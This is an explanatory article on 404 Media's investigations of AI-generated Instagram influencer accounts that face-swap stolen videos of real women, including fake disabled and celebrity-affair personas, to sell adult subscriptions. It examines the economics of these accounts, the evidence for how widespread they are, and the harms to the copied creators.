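# 404 Media's investigations of AI-generated influencer accounts on Instagram

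## The first report, April 2024: AI faces on stolen videos

An AI influencer is a social media persona that its operators present as a real person, but whose face, and often whole body, comes from an AI image generator. The news site 404 Media has investigated such accounts on Instagram, Meta's photo and video platform, since April 2024. Jason Koebler, Samantha Cole, Emanuel Maiberg and Joseph Cox founded the small, journalist-owned outlet in August 2023 after leaving Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, and they rely largely on paying readers. Their launch statement listed sex, porn and artificial intelligence among their subjects, and said their earlier reporting had "introduced the world to deepfakes", videos in which software puts one person's face on another's body.

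Artificial personas were already familiar on Instagram. *Is AI killing the social media star?* (Contreras, 2024) described Lil Miquela, a computer-generated 19-year-old with more than 2.6 million followers and sponsorship deals with BMW and the clothing company Pacsun. *Those “AI Influencers” Are Deepfaking Fake Faces Onto Real Women’s Bodies* (Tangermann) reported that a Spanish agency, The Clueless, said its AI model Aitana earned it up to $11,000 a month. The companies behind these characters said openly that they had invented them.

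404 Media's *'AI Instagram Influencers' Are Deepfaking Their Faces Onto Real Women's Bodies* describes accounts whose operators downloaded Reels (short videos that Instagram also recommends to people who don't follow the account) from real models and sex workers, replaced their faces with AI-generated ones, and used the results to sell subscriptions. Koebler wrote the article, which 404 Media's podcast credits to "Jason". The site's November 2024 follow-up, *Inside the Booming 'AI Pimping' Industry*, dates it to April.

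### How a face swap works

A face swap replaces the face in an existing picture or video. *VFace* (2026), a technical paper, defines the task as moving one face's identity onto a target while keeping the target's pose, expression, lighting and background. The simplest approach to video handles one frame at a time. In each frame, the software finds the face, estimates the angle of the head and the position of the eyes and mouth, draws the new face to match under the same light, and blends the edges into the picture. When the altered frames play in order, a different person appears to make the original movements.

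Because the software processes each frame separately, small mismatches between neighboring frames can appear as flicker, or the face can slowly drift until it resembles someone else. Researchers have since worked on both problems. *CanonSwap* (2025) separates a face's appearance from its motion so that the software can change only the appearance. *Preserving Source Video Realism* (2025) reports convincing swaps in long takes, in complicated light and behind semi-transparent objects. Both papers came out after Koebler's article, and any glitch that gave a swapped Reel away in early 2024 is a poor guide to the videos of late 2026.

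Face swapping appeals to operators because it leaves most of the original video unchanged. Many of the fully generated pictures on Instagram in 2024 were recognizable as AI-generated, but a face-swapped Reel shows a real body moving through a real room, with one small area of the image replaced.

Using an invented face also makes the fakes harder to spot. When a famous actor appears in a porn scene, viewers have good reason to doubt that the actor would have filmed it. They have nothing to compare an invented face with, and the woman who made the original video is usually not famous enough for a stranger to recognize her clip. 404 Media found the fakes very hard to detect without the original alongside. A creator's own followers are the most likely to notice, though they may have to rely on the background, and a creator with a small audience has fewer people who might do so. Sternlicht (2024)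 reported in *Faceswap deepfakes are a growing problem online that’s costing creators millions* that Ashley Suarez, an American creator with nearly 500,000 followers, heard about her copies from fans who recognized her parents' home and told her the video looked just like hers "but it's not your face".

Software that compares videos can identify a stolen one more easily than a person scrolling can. Takedown Piracy, which removes stolen adult content, records tens of thousands of small visual details from each client's video. Its marketing chief told Jessica Klein (2026), in *MIT Technology Review*, that the software can still match a video after the face has been changed. The method works only for videos already on file.

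### From a stolen Reel to a subscription

On March 22, 2024, the Australian model Ella Cervetto posted a video on Instagram, where she had 1.4 million followers. On March 24, the same video appeared on the page of "Adrianna Avellino", with Adrianna's face in place of Cervetto's and a caption asking viewers whether they wanted to be friends or more than friends. The altered video had 4,540 likes when 404 Media looked. The Avellino account had 94,000 followers. Some of its photographs were clearly AI-generated, but it also had dozens of altered videos of real women. The account linked to Fanvue, a subscription site similar to OnlyFans that allows AI-generated personas, including in adult content. A subscription to Adrianna cost $5 a month there.

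The operator used the stolen clip, which Cervetto had filmed and posed in, to advertise to Instagram users and collected the money on another site. The amount is unknown because Koebler had follower counts and prices but no subscriber numbers.

Selling on OnlyFans would have been harder. According to Sternlicht, OnlyFans barred creators who use AI from earning money and required creators to upload a driver's license matching the person in their content. Fanvue also asked for a license, but users of a hacking forum said that nobody checked whether the photo matched. Their claim is unverified, and Fanvue did not answer Sternlicht's questions. It did tell Koebler that the content broke its terms and that it had removed one account while it investigated.

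A larger account, "Sophie Skye", had 258,000 followers and sold subscriptions for $20 a month through Patreon, a membership site. Many of its videos came from BlackWidOF, an OnlyFans model with 607,000 followers on Instagram and 1.6 million on TikTok. One altered clip drew 15,686 likes. On Patreon, 404 Media found the same AI face on the body of a different woman, Angela White, one of the world's best-known porn performers. A third account, "Aurora Kate Harris", had passed 100,000 followers before Meta deleted it during Koebler's reporting. Meta deleted two more accounts after he sent it links.

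Each persona kept the same face in all its videos while the bodies changed. One of Adrianna's Reels used Cervetto's body, and others used that of a model called Cece Rose. Followers recognize the face, so it has to stay the same, but the body can be that of any woman of roughly the right build, so the operator does not depend on any one creator to keep posting. Followers might notice the body changing, however, and one tutorial Koebler watched advised choosing Reels that showed similar figures and hair colors.

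Reporters in India documented the same method outside the adult business. In *Deepfake Instagram Influencer Steals Hearts, Reels And Morphs Faces Using AI*, Rebelo investigated "Ira Sharma", an account opened in November 2023 that had gathered more than 260,000 followers, mostly young men. Rebelo traced at least three of its videos to other women and teenage creators. A laboratory at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur found signs of alteration in every clip it examined and judged that they looked like face swaps, though it could not tell which software had made them. Nine linked accounts used variations of the same name, and a tenth posted the same videos under another alias. Rebelo says the aim of such accounts is paid promotion for brands. Koebler's examples lack this kind of laboratory confirmation, because he checked them by eye.

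### The tip and the tutorials

The story began with a reader who, with a friend, had identified a handful of the accounts and made a game of spotting them. They told 404 Media that someone was stealing videos from OnlyFans creators, swapping in an AI face, posing as a new creator on Instagram and linking to dummy OnlyFans accounts. (The two accounts whose sales pages Koebler described used Fanvue and Patreon.) Koebler then set altered videos beside their originals. This is strong evidence for a single clip, because the room and the movements match and only the face differs. In Cervetto's case, the dates also show who copied whom.

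The tipster said that after you interact with a few of these videos, Instagram "starts to serve you more and more", and that the fakes came to make up much of their Reels feed. This is one user's impression, but it fits what DiResta and Goldstein (2024) found on Facebook, which Meta also owns. They studied pages that posted AI-generated images without saying so, and found that Facebook sometimes recommended those images to users, including the researchers themselves. Instagram's recommendations may work differently. If the tipster was right, people who look for such accounts will soon see many of them and may overestimate how common they are.

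A YouTube guide was better evidence that more than a few people were using this trick. It was published by a verified channel with 135,000 followers and reached 340,000 views. The guide's maker used an AI voice to explain that a persona "will be more believable if you create Reels", and that there was no need to film any. The maker picked a stranger's Instagram account, downloaded every Reel on it and put the AI face on the stranger's body. Cervetto and BlackWidOF have large audiences who might recognize a stolen video and tell them, but this stranger had just over 2,000 followers and may never find out.

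A second guide, by another YouTuber, had 1.7 million views. Its persona was "based on a real person", the athlete and model Mikayla Demaiter, and he used her TikTok videos to make it. A note in the comments discouraged viewers from using other people's videos and suggested asking a girlfriend, sister or mother, or hiring someone on the freelance marketplace Fiverr. In a later video, the same YouTuber bought a clip from a model on Fiverr. He told viewers not to steal, then showed them footage of the actor Margot Robbie talking about her childhood, altered so that his AI influencer appeared to be speaking. He ended by stating as fact that OnlyFans accounts without a face earn three times less than accounts with one, and gave this as a reason to build a persona. One of the top comments celebrated the idea of a man collecting the money that other men spend on women online.

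404 Media did not name the videos because they were still up and YouTube had acknowledged its questions but not answered them. Rebelo found similar step-by-step guides in Hindi. View counts don't show how many people followed the tutorials, since many people watch them only out of curiosity.

The three accounts that Koebler named had about 450,000 followers between them, perhaps with some overlap, so the method could clearly attract an audience. But the accounts came from a tip and some further searching, not a sample, so nobody could use them to estimate how many AI influencers Instagram had, what share used stolen footage, or what a typical operator earned. 404 Media didn't attempt a count until later in the year. The figures available at the time were weak. Kunal Anand, whose company Takedowns.AI charges creators to find and remove copies, told Sternlicht that face swaps had risen 500%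 in recent months, but her article gives no starting number, and his company profits from the problem. An anonymous forum user claimed to have made more than $100,000 since January.

The practice began before 2024. Suarez first found her own footage with another face on it around 2021, about three years before Sternlicht's June 2024 article. It is unclear whether that face was AI-generated or belonged to someone else. By 2024, swapping faces had come to require little skill.

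### The woman whose body it is

Koebler's main argument is that the women in the underlying footage are also victims, because their work and their bodies are stolen. He wrote in 404 Media's article that this harm has been hidden since deepfakes appeared in 2017, because people usually think of the victim as the person whose face appears. His colleague Samantha Cole made the case at more length in 404 Media's *Laws About Deepfakes Can’t Leave Sex Workers Behind*, an essay based on the observation that there are "at least two people in every deepfake". One is the person being impersonated, and the other is a woman whose face has been erased but whose body is still on show. This second woman is almost always a porn worker who chooses carefully whom she shares her body with.

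AI influencers make the argument stronger because the person whose face appears usually does not exist. Adrianna Avellino's face, for example, does not belong to a celebrity who could complain. Apart from subscribers who believe they are supporting a real woman, the only people wronged are those whose videos the operator took. A rule based on whose face appears in a video would not protect them. The persona modeled on Demaiter is a partial exception.

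Before 404 Media existed, an essay in the magazine Real Life asked what deepfakes do to the performers whose bodies carry the swapped faces. It was written soon after the US Congress passed the FOSTA/SESTA laws on online sex trafficking in 2018. The essay proposed protecting these performers on the basis of bodily integrity rather than privacy, since a court is unlikely to find that someone who willingly published explicit videos had a reasonable expectation of privacy. It treated an image of a body as an extension of the person, which nobody may fundamentally alter without her consent.

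That claim goes further than an objection to stolen work, as the Fiverr clip shows. The model who made it got paid, so her work was not stolen. But if nobody told her that another face would replace hers, she had not agreed to that, and by the essay's standard she was still wronged. Paying for footage also does not stop the audience from believing in a woman who does not exist.

It was unclear how much the law could help creators. Anand told Sternlicht that platforms had at first rejected his company's complaints, arguing that a face-swapped video was a "transformative work", a new creation that copyright law may permit. Kristin Grant, an intellectual property lawyer, thought creators might do better with the right of publicity, which in many US states forbids the commercial use of a person's likeness without permission. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told MIT Technology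 Review that US law does not really treat a deepfake as an invasion of privacy if nothing about the body shows whose it is. A stolen Reel is easier to attribute than most deepfakes, because the original is often still online with a date on it.

Koebler's article quotes none of the women whose videos the accounts took, so it argues that they were harmed without documenting the harm. Other reporters found people who described it. Suarez deleted her social media accounts and began seeing a therapist; later her family went into debt paying Takedowns.AI between $2,000 and $3,000 a month. Pushti Shah, a creator from Vadodara with about 24,200 followers, was one of the women whose videos the Ira Sharma account took. She told Rebelo that she worried about both impersonation and the theft of her work. A former porn performer whom MIT Technology Review calls Jennifer discovered a video of hers from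 around 2013 with another woman's face on it, and described the "terrible feeling" of being part of someone else's abuse. Her distress probably differs from Shah's, since her case involved explicit footage and Shah posts pictures of her outfits.

Lost income is harder to establish. "Julia Rossi", an account that used face-swapped videos of the Miami creator Carolina Samani, reached 210,000 followers, about half as many as Samani had gained in years of posting. Nobody has shown how many of those followers would otherwise have paid Samani.

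## The November 2024 investigation: the business and the creators it copies

Seven months after Koebler's first article, 404 Media published *Inside the Booming 'AI Pimping' Industry*, an investigation produced with support from the magazine WIRED. "AI pimping" is the operators' own name for making money from AI influencers, often with other people's material. Koebler's April article had started from a reader's tip about a handful of accounts. For the new investigation, the reporters reviewed more than 1,000 Instagram accounts, the channels on the chat service Discord where operators trade tips, and several guides to the business. They concluded that it was now "trivially easy" to make and monetize an AI influencer with off-the-shelf tools, some of them available in Apple's and Google's app stores.

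### What the reporters counted

Most of the accounts came from a list compiled by Alexios Mantzarlis, who directs the security, trust and safety initiative at Cornell Tech and used to work on trust and safety at Google. He stumbled on one AI influencer while using Instagram and began collecting them because, he told 404 Media, they might be an early sign of what all social media would look like in five years. His list grew to about 900 accounts.

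About 100 of the accounts that the reporters reviewed had posted at least some face-swapped video, usually taken from models and adult performers. Of those 100, 60 stated in their bios that the persona was AI-generated, with phrases such as "virtual model & influencer", and 40 gave no such notice. The other 900 or so accounts posted only wholly generated images. (That figure is a result of the count and has nothing to do with the length of Mantzarlis's list.)

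The article's opening sentence describes "hundreds" of AI influencers stealing videos from real models and adult creators, but the reporters found about 100. Instagram as a whole may well have had hundreds, since the review was far from complete, but that is an extrapolation. The 100 could also be an undercount, because a face swap is hard to recognize without the original video.

Operators can also take a woman's likeness from photographs. 404 Media found that some of the wholly generated images came from software trained on real photographs, and that some personas resembled celebrities. To train an image generator on a particular woman, an operator feeds it pictures of her until it can produce new ones of the same face or body in other clothes and places. She loses control of her likeness even though none of her footage appears. It is unclear how many of the 900 accounts did this to a recognizable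 person.

The 60 disclosures appear in bios on profile pages, which someone who comes across a Reel in the feed may never open. Their wording can also mislead. One bio read "all photos crafted with AI and apps". Anyone who reads that and then watches a face-swapped video will probably assume that software generated the whole clip, when a real woman filmed it. The operator has admitted that the face is artificial but has still concealed the creator whose video was used.

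### Why the list can't measure prevalence

Mantzarlis believed he could easily have found 900 more accounts, and 404 Media reported that he didn't only because Instagram restricted the account he was using to gather them. The reporters kept their own spreadsheet for a while but gave up because there were too many accounts to track, as Koebler told a radio interviewer in Marketplace's *"AI pimping" accounts are exploding on social media* (2024). The length of such a list depends mainly on when the collecting stops, so a list of 1,000 wouldn't show whether Instagram had 2,000 such accounts or 200,000.

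The proportions are no more reliable. Koebler told Marketplace that Instagram kept recommending more AI influencers to his team, as it had to the tipster in April. Anyone who follows those recommendations will collect accounts that resemble the ones already on the list. Accounts that call themselves virtual models are easy to find with a search, but a collector might never notice a convincing persona with no disclaimer. The true share of face-swapping accounts that don't mention AI could therefore be well above 40%. Estimating how common AI influencers are would require a random sample of accounts, or of the Reels that ordinary users see, and Meta is best placed to draw either.

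404 Media also wrote that a niche problem had "industrialized in scale". Operators could by then buy tools, scripts and training from one another, which supports the claim better than the number of accounts does. The count is weak evidence because the reporters looked much harder in the autumn than in the spring.

### Subscriptions

Most operators still followed the plan Koebler had described in April, using Instagram to find customers for a subscription site. Customers there could often buy individual pictures too, which were very often sexual. Almost all of the personas that Koebler's team saw were female, while many of the operators were men and said so when asked. Koebler told Marketplace that some guide writers called the trade the "loneliness business" because the customer is paying for the fantasy that a real woman is there. Operators used scripts for talking to customers, and many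 used bots to do it. One selling point in the guides was that an AI influencer can have 1,000 pictures of Bali in seconds, while a human model has to travel there to pose.

Some of the most useful income figures predate the investigation. Hogg (2024) reported in *AI influencers are making their secretive creators tens of thousands of dollars* that the persona Emily Pellegrini brought in $23,000 in January 2024, up from $6,000 the previous October. The figures came from Fanvue, the platform where Pellegrini's subscribers paid. The company should know what its customers spend, but it was trying to attract AI operators, so it had a reason to publicize Pellegrini's success.

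A university student who ran a smaller persona, Hailey Lopez, told Hogg that it had 150 paying subscribers and brought in between $2,500 and $4,000 a month, or $17 to $27 per subscriber. A subscription to Adrianna Avellino cost $5. If Lopez's price was similar, most of the money must have come from extras such as pictures sold individually. Lopez's profiles called her a "virtual girlfriend" but did not directly mention that she was artificial.

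The work took more effort than the guides suggest. Lopez's operator spent a few hours a day on pictures and chat. According to Hogg, Pellegrini's operator told the Daily Mail that they had worked 14 to 16 hours a day to create the ideal model, and now spent eight talking to fans. More recently, Moneywise reported that the operator of Emily Hart, a conservative persona, said he made a few thousand dollars a month from subscriptions and MAGA-themed clothing. These figures all come from operators or companies, and operators who earned nothing had little reason to talk to journalists.

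### What a million views is worth

Instagram also pays some creators directly for Reels, though Meta doesn't publish the rate. Dexter Thomas asked a few influencers about it for an article on AI-generated disaster videos, *Inside the Economy of AI Spammers Getting Rich by Exploiting Disasters*, which 404 Media republished in early 2025. He wrote that the recent rate seemed to be $100 to $120 per million views.

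404 Media found that Adrianna's Fanvue page charged $5 a month. At that price, 20 to 24 subscriptions bring in the same amount, before fees, as a million views on Instagram. An operator who gains one subscriber for every 42,000 to 50,000 views earns as much from subscriptions as from Instagram, and earns more if subscribers stay for a second month. If the subscription site keeps a fifth of the money, the operator needs 25 to 30 subscribers per million views. At Sophie Skye's price of $20, five or six are enough before fees.

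Thomas's rate is rough because it comes from a few people, it varies with the audience, and the account he was writing about posted burning landmarks and rescued animals rather than an AI influencer. We also don't know how many viewers of an AI influencer go on to subscribe, so we can't use the comparison to estimate what a typical operator makes. But at Thomas's rate, an account would need between 21 and 40 million views every month to earn from views alone what Lopez's operator reported from 150 subscribers, so for most operators a Reel is mainly an advertisement for subscriptions.

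This also helps explain why operators, as Koebler told Marketplace, favored Reels that had already gone viral. A clip that drew a large audience once has a fair chance of doing so again with a new face on it, and the original creator has already found out what people will watch.

### Links, courses and later variations

Operators can also try to earn money from the many followers who will never pay for a subscription. The accounts that 404 Media reviewed linked to dating sites and AI apps. Such links usually earn a commission for each visitor who signs up or spends money. It is unclear how much AI influencers make this way.

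People who want to run AI influencers are another market. The man behind Emily Pellegrini calls himself Professor EP. In 2024, he converted her entire account to teaching people how to make an AI influencer. Koebler recalled on Marketplace that the class cost "something like $250". Professor EP claims to have made $1 million in less than six months from Emily and two other personas, Fiona Pellegrini and Bailey Moore, according to In Full Transparency's *FYI*, a newsletter article about AI influencers.

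Professor EP's claim to have made a million dollars in six months helps sell his course. That would be about $167,000 a month, more than seven times the revenue Fanvue reported for Emily Pellegrini in January 2024. Her revenue had nearly quadrupled in the three months before that, and he had two other personas, so the claim isn't impossible. But 4,000 students paying $250 each would also bring in a million dollars. A prospective student can't tell from the total whether the money came from the personas' subscribers or from earlier students.

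A screenshot of his earnings wouldn't prove them, because such figures can be faked. 404 Media's podcast episode *LARPING* covers influencers who use fake dashboards from OnlyFans and the payment company Stripe to sell get-rich-quick courses. In *How I Bought a Private Jet by Selling 10 Subscriptions*, a reporter faked 404 Media's own sales figures, using a slider to set the number of new subscribers to 164, more or less at random.

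Some courses may teach students to copy particular women. In January 2026 three women in their 20s sued a group of AI entrepreneurs in Arizona, accusing them of using the women's photos to make deepfake pornography and sexualized chatbots, The Independent reported in *Arizona women sue AI startup coach*. Their *Complaint and Petition for Damages* alleges that a service called AI ModelForge teaches customers to create AI influencers from real women without their consent, promote these influencers on Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat, and make money from them on Fanvue.

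One of the women's lawyers said that another defendant, CreatorCore, claims to create 1,000 "influencers" a week, according to Axios' *Arizona women's deepfake lawsuit targets AI porn industry* (2026). These are allegations, and the weekly figure is a company boast reported by the opposing side. If the account is accurate, 404 Media would have classed pictures made this way as wholly generated, and a count of face-swapped videos would have missed the women in them.

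Operators have since found other ways to make money. Indicator's *This network of AI thirst traps repeatedly promoted a gambling website* describes 23 Instagram accounts, with more than 2 million followers in total, whose personas wore the logo of the betting site 1win. Indicator suggested that operators might be diversifying because too many AI influencers now had Fanvue pages.

Another approach gets around OnlyFans' stricter rules on AI by using an invented face to attract followers on Instagram and a real woman's body, apparently with her cooperation, on the paid page. A fake soldier with a million Instagram followers had an OnlyFans page that OnlyFans said belonged to a creator who had verified her identity. According to Indicator's *The Instagram AI influencer grift is evolving*, the pictures there appeared to show a real woman with her face hidden. The free videos no longer have to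 be of models, either. In October 2026, Torpey (2026) reported in *AI Comedians Are Stealing Jokes on Instagram to Sell OnlyFans Subscriptions* that accounts were copying comedians' sets.

### Lost reach

Elaina St James, an adult content creator who promotes her work on Instagram, gave 404 Media the investigation's clearest figures on harm. She had typically received between 1 and 5 million views a month. She said that since AI influencers had multiplied, she had gone ten months without passing 1 million and had sometimes stayed below 500,000. She called the AI accounts "probably one of the reasons" for the decline and said that changes to Instagram's algorithm could also have contributed.

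St James is right to be cautious. Her views fell steeply, but she is only one creator, and Instagram was changing in other ways at the same time. Koebler told Marketplace that Instagram had been promoting Reels in recent months and that Meta, which he described as not very welcoming to adult performers, had banned many of their accounts. If Instagram had also begun showing performers like her to fewer people, she would have lost views even without AI influencers. Her explanation is plausible but unproven without a comparison to other kinds of creators. If AI influencers caused the drop, creators in her line of work should have lost more reach than, say, cooks or carpenters with audiences of similar size.

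Her financial loss is equally uncertain. At the rate Thomas reported, four million fewer views a month would cost a creator less than $500 in payments from Instagram. The larger loss would be the subscribers those views might have brought to her own page, but their number is unknown.

Losing reach is a separate harm from having a video stolen, because an AI influencer that uses no stolen footage still competes with St James for the same viewers. About nine in ten of the accounts that 404 Media reviewed posted only generated images, so if Instagram had deleted all the face-swapping accounts in that group, she would have had nearly as many rivals as before. Even an openly artificial persona can take work from people. The agency behind Aitana now estimates that she generates $75,000 to $100,000 a month from brand deals, paid posts and a software product, according to News Controller's *AI influencers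 are here* (2026), a blog's repost of a Business Insider article. A lawyer quoted in the article said that the brands she works with showed little interest in AI influencers, so it is unclear how much of that money would otherwise have gone to humans.

### Copied videos

A creator can prove direct copying more easily than lost reach, because she can point to her own clothes and furniture. In 2023, Ashley Suarez learned that a persona called Elizabeth Reid was using pictures of her showing off dresses and hairstyles. Her followers recognized her parents' home in them. Sternlicht reported that the persona's operator made money from fans' gifts and from pornography.

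Takedowns.AI, the removal company that Suarez paid, complained to Instagram, which replied that the company might not be authorized to act for her. Instagram asked for a report from Suarez's own email address or proof of authorization. Takedowns.AI followed the instructions and received the same reply. It then wrote directly to the Reid account and threatened legal action, and the account was gone within days. Suarez's case is evidence of distress and a cost of thousands of dollars a month, but not of lost views.

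Gracie Nielson's case separates the two harms even more clearly. In January 2026, a TikTok comment led Nielson, a fashion and lifestyle creator with more than 600,000 followers, to a shot-for-shot copy of a video she had posted months earlier. It showed the same outfit, pose and corner of her California home. She told Business Insider she remembered thinking, "This is my body, just with somebody else's face." The clip belonged to Sienna Rose, supposedly a neo-soul singer, who had more than 1.5 million monthly listeners on Spotify. The streaming service Deezer had flagged Rose's music as AI-generated, and her videos seemed to copy other creators' backdrops and movements too.

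This copy appeared on TikTok and promoted music. It shows that the practice had spread beyond Instagram accounts that sell adult content, but it isn't evidence about those accounts. The copy used Nielson's body and house, and she posted a video comparing it with her original. Her video drew more than 2.4 million views.

Nielson might have a claim under the right of publicity, but lawsuits are expensive and a worthwhile payoff isn't guaranteed, Business Insider noted. The article's preferred remedy is for creators to be visibly human by talking about their insecurities, leaving in their mistakes and posting grainy footage. That may help them compete with flawless generated models, but it does much less to protect them from copying, because an operator can put a new face on an unpolished video as easily as on a polished one.

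A friend and a follower sent Paige Davis a copy of a video she had filmed in her car. She told Tom's Guide for *Digital body snatchers* that the copy kept her voice, outfit, gestures and seatbelt and changed only her face. Thousands of her followers reported it, and within 48 hours all of them received a notice that it didn't violate community standards. The platform removed the copy days later, then restored it after another two days. It came down permanently only after Davis filed a formal intellectual property claim, which took 20 minutes to fill out and required government identification, timestamps and legal language.

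Filing a formal claim is harder for an adult performer, who may work under a stage name and have reasons not to put her legal name on a complaint. Even an ordinary report can feel risky. Koebler told Marketplace that St James wanted to report the AI accounts to Meta but worried that doing so would invite scrutiny of her own account, and that many of the other people his team spoke to had similar fears. The number of complaints Meta receives therefore probably understates how often operators copy these creators.

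## Fake disabled influencers and other invented personas, 2025 and 2026

On March 19, 2025, 404 Media published Emanuel Maiberg's *People Are Using AI to Create Influencers With Down Syndrome*, about a network of Instagram accounts that stole videos from real women and altered their faces so that they appeared to have Down syndrome. The article described a business that otherwise worked like those in the earlier investigations, with links from Instagram to sites where the operators sold adult content. Because Down syndrome often affects facial features, an operator could create the persona with a face swap and leave the rest of the stolen video unchanged.

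The largest account, "Maria Dopari", had 148,000 followers, according to KnowTechie's summary of Maiberg's findings, *AI pimping is the latest hellscape we apparently need to deal with*. Most of the accounts didn't mention AI on Instagram. Some operators admitted using AI on their sales pages, which customers saw only after following a link. One of these pages had a disclaimer that the persona did "not actually have don't syndrome".

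Know Your Meme's *Who Are The 'AI Down Syndrome Models' On Instagram?* (2025) tentatively traced the trend to January 2025 and an account that has since disappeared. The operator had copied a real influencer's videos and altered her face so that she appeared to have Down syndrome. In one video, she complained light-heartedly about men staring at her in the gym, and men reposted the altered clip with puns about the condition.

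### Linking the accounts

Maiberg concluded that the accounts were connected because they reused the same Instagram bios and videos, and because some of them linked to the same sales pages. One account, Maria, had posted exactly the same videos as Maria Dopari with a different face. Its operator also seems to have made a mistake, because in three videos posted between March 6 and 8, Maria had the face of another persona, Lana, before her usual face returned. Lana appeared under several variations of the name "lana.down", and the most popular of those accounts had 43,800 followers.

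The matching bios and Reels are weak evidence, because anyone can copy a bio and two unconnected operators can steal the same popular Reel. A shared sales page is better evidence because it suggests that the money goes to the same place, but only some of the accounts shared one. The wrong face more likely means that one person or team was making videos for both personas and mixed them up. Maria's operator could instead have stolen three of Lana's videos from a rival, but someone who could swap faces would surely have put Maria's face on them first.

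It is still unclear who was behind the network or how many people were involved. 404 Media found some of the original videos, which establishes that those videos were stolen.

### The women in the videos and people with Down syndrome

Maiberg called this one of the more uncomfortable stories he had worked on at the site. He wrote in *Behind the Blog*, a 404 Media staff column, that he and his colleagues had mostly settled on "exploitative", but that he was still looking for the right way to describe the operators. This may be difficult partly because the operators exploit two groups of people, who have different complaints.

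Creators whose videos the operators took lose control of their footage and of images of their bodies, as Ella Cervetto did in 2024. If an operator instead hired a model and told her exactly what the software would do, she would not have this complaint, but people with Down syndrome would still object because the operator would be pretending to be one of them and selling a sexualized version of their condition.

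CBS News' *Why people are using AI to fake disabilities like Down syndrome online*, from spring 2025, identified more than 30 accounts impersonating people with Down syndrome on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. Only a few disclosed that they used AI. The operators used hashtags that people with Down syndrome use to find one another, so their videos appeared next to those of real advocates. Some operators invented criticism to respond to. One account with more than 130,000 followers promoted an adult site. Its owner, who went by "Sara", told CBS News that she made good money from it but gave no figure. The operator of another account claimed to be raising money for the National Down Syndrome Society, a US advocacy group that had never heard of her.

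Alex Bolden, who has Down syndrome and works for the society, told CBS News that it was "not right to steal our stories just to get attention online". He took years to gain 24,000 Instagram followers, a number some impersonators reached in a few months. The society's president, Kandi Pickard, said that only people with Down syndrome should speak about what it is like to have it. Her colleague Michelle Sagan had more than once seen the faces of friends with Down syndrome in AI posts.

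Bolden's comparison shows how quickly a fake account can grow, but not that it took followers from him. Many people who follow a flirtatious fake persona would probably never have followed an advocate. His objection doesn't depend on lost followers, because someone who learns about Down syndrome mainly through these accounts will get a false idea of it from people who don't have it.

A year later, British organizations made similar complaints about a wider range of conditions. In *AI used to make 'fetishised' images of disabled women*, a March 2026 AFP report published by eNCA, the Down's Syndrome Association called the trend a scam that could hurt people with the condition. Kamran Mallick, who runs Disability Rights UK, compared the images to historical freak shows. AFP also noted that disabled women in Britain are nearly twice as likely as other women to be sexually assaulted, which helps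 explain why charities find sexual content especially troubling, though AFP cited no evidence that the images add to that risk.

Other groups also objected to inaccuracies. Vitiligo causes white patches on the skin, but AFP found a persona with the condition whose body was exactly half white and half brown. Another persona, with albinism, was driving without glasses, although many people with albinism have poor eyesight. Mio, a British influencer with albinism, complained that AI images spread the false idea that people like her have red eyes. The Vitiligo Society said that presenting invented people as real members of the community was misinformation.

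By June 2026, some operators were trying to attract pity. AFP's *AI-generated videos use Down syndrome to make sales* (2026) described generated characters with Down syndrome who claimed to be bullied for selling crafts and asked viewers to support their struggling businesses by buying from them. Some of the pottery had first appeared in real creators' videos. Nathan Rowe of Down Syndrome International, which had earlier complained to Meta about the sexualized deepfakes, said these videos crowd out real entrepreneurs with the condition. He also worried that they reinforce the idea that people with Down syndrome can't make such things, and that any video showing them doing so must be AI. That belief would also hurt potters whose work nobody had copied.

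### Fake affairs with celebrities

In January 2026, Maiberg reported on AI influencers made to look as if they had slept with famous men. 404 Media's *Instagram AI Influencers Are Defaming Celebrities With Sex Scandals* named the basketball player LeBron James, the streamer iShowSpeed and the actor Dwayne Johnson among the targets. One operator targeted Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, shortly after the United States captured him.

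Most of the Reels first showed the persona beside the celebrity, often in a selfie, with the words "How it started", and then showed them in bed. Many used one of a handful of audio clips, and tapping on a clip brought up dozens more Reels with the same sound. Maiberg dated the trend to around December 2025. That fits Indicator's *How AI generated influencers exploit celebrities to sell synthetic nudes*, which separately found half a dozen accounts posting fake celebrity pictures, one of them from December 7.

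404 Media reported that one Reel with iShowSpeed had 14.5 million views and one with the fighter Jon Jones had 7.7 million. The profiles didn't disclose that the women were artificial, but they linked to Fanvue pages that did. In *Here's What Palantir Is Really Building*, an episode of the site's podcast, Maiberg said he thought Fanvue had added these notices in response to 404 Media's reporting, but that they were in the fine print at the bottom and easy to miss.

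It is unclear how many viewers believe the pictures are real. Maiberg said that some commenters point out that they are AI, while others post fire emojis and declarations of love, and that some of the admirers may be bots. His colleague Samantha Cole had sent private messages to many such men without getting a useful answer. One liked three years of her posts but never replied. Maiberg saw the Fanvue pages' paying subscribers as better evidence. The sales show demand for these personas, but they don't show that the buyers were fooled, since a customer may have read the notice and not minded.

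The men in these pictures, unlike most of the women whose videos operators steal, are famous and can afford lawyers. Jason Koebler said on the podcast that James sent a cease-and-desist letter in 2025 to a company making other AI videos of him, and its members stopped. Koebler thought a few more legal threats might push platforms to moderate such material, and perhaps discourage operators from using people's likenesses at all. But within months of the letter, James had become a favorite subject of other operators.

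The headline's use of "defaming" is also debatable. Maiberg said on the podcast that the operators were lying about affairs, without any suggestion of parody, and that this could be defamation. His co-host Joseph Cox doubted that it would count as libel under US law, and no court had ruled on it.

### The conjoined twins

"Valeria and Camelia" were presented as 25-year-old conjoined twins from Florida who shared one body. Their account joined Instagram in December 2025, according to The Standard's *AI generated conjoined twins amass 280k followers with fabricated intimate life*, which spells the second name "Camila". 404 Media's *Two Heads, Three Boobs* reported that the account had gained more than 260,000 followers in six weeks, so Maiberg's article dates from January or early February 2026. The operator answered followers' questions with a detailed backstory about dating and strangers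 staring. Nothing on the account mentioned AI, though Maiberg thought its use was obvious.

The account linked to a page of links, which led to a paid channel on the messaging app Telegram. Customers pay in "stars", a currency they buy from Telegram in packages. Joining the channel cost 692 stars, and the smallest package it offered was 750 stars for $11.79. Maiberg multiplied that price by the channel's 225 subscribers and concluded that the channel seemed to have generated "at least $2,652.75".

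That figure assumes that every subscriber bought one small package to join, so it estimates what customers spent, including the 58 stars each would have had left over. Counting only the 692 stars gives a better estimate of what the channel took in. The largest package, 150,000 stars for $2,329, gives a slightly lower price per star.

| What is counted for each subscriber | Cost per subscriber | Total for 225 |
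|---|---|---|
| One package of 750 stars | $11.79 | $2,652.75 |
| 692 stars at the small package's rate | $10.88 | about $2,448 |
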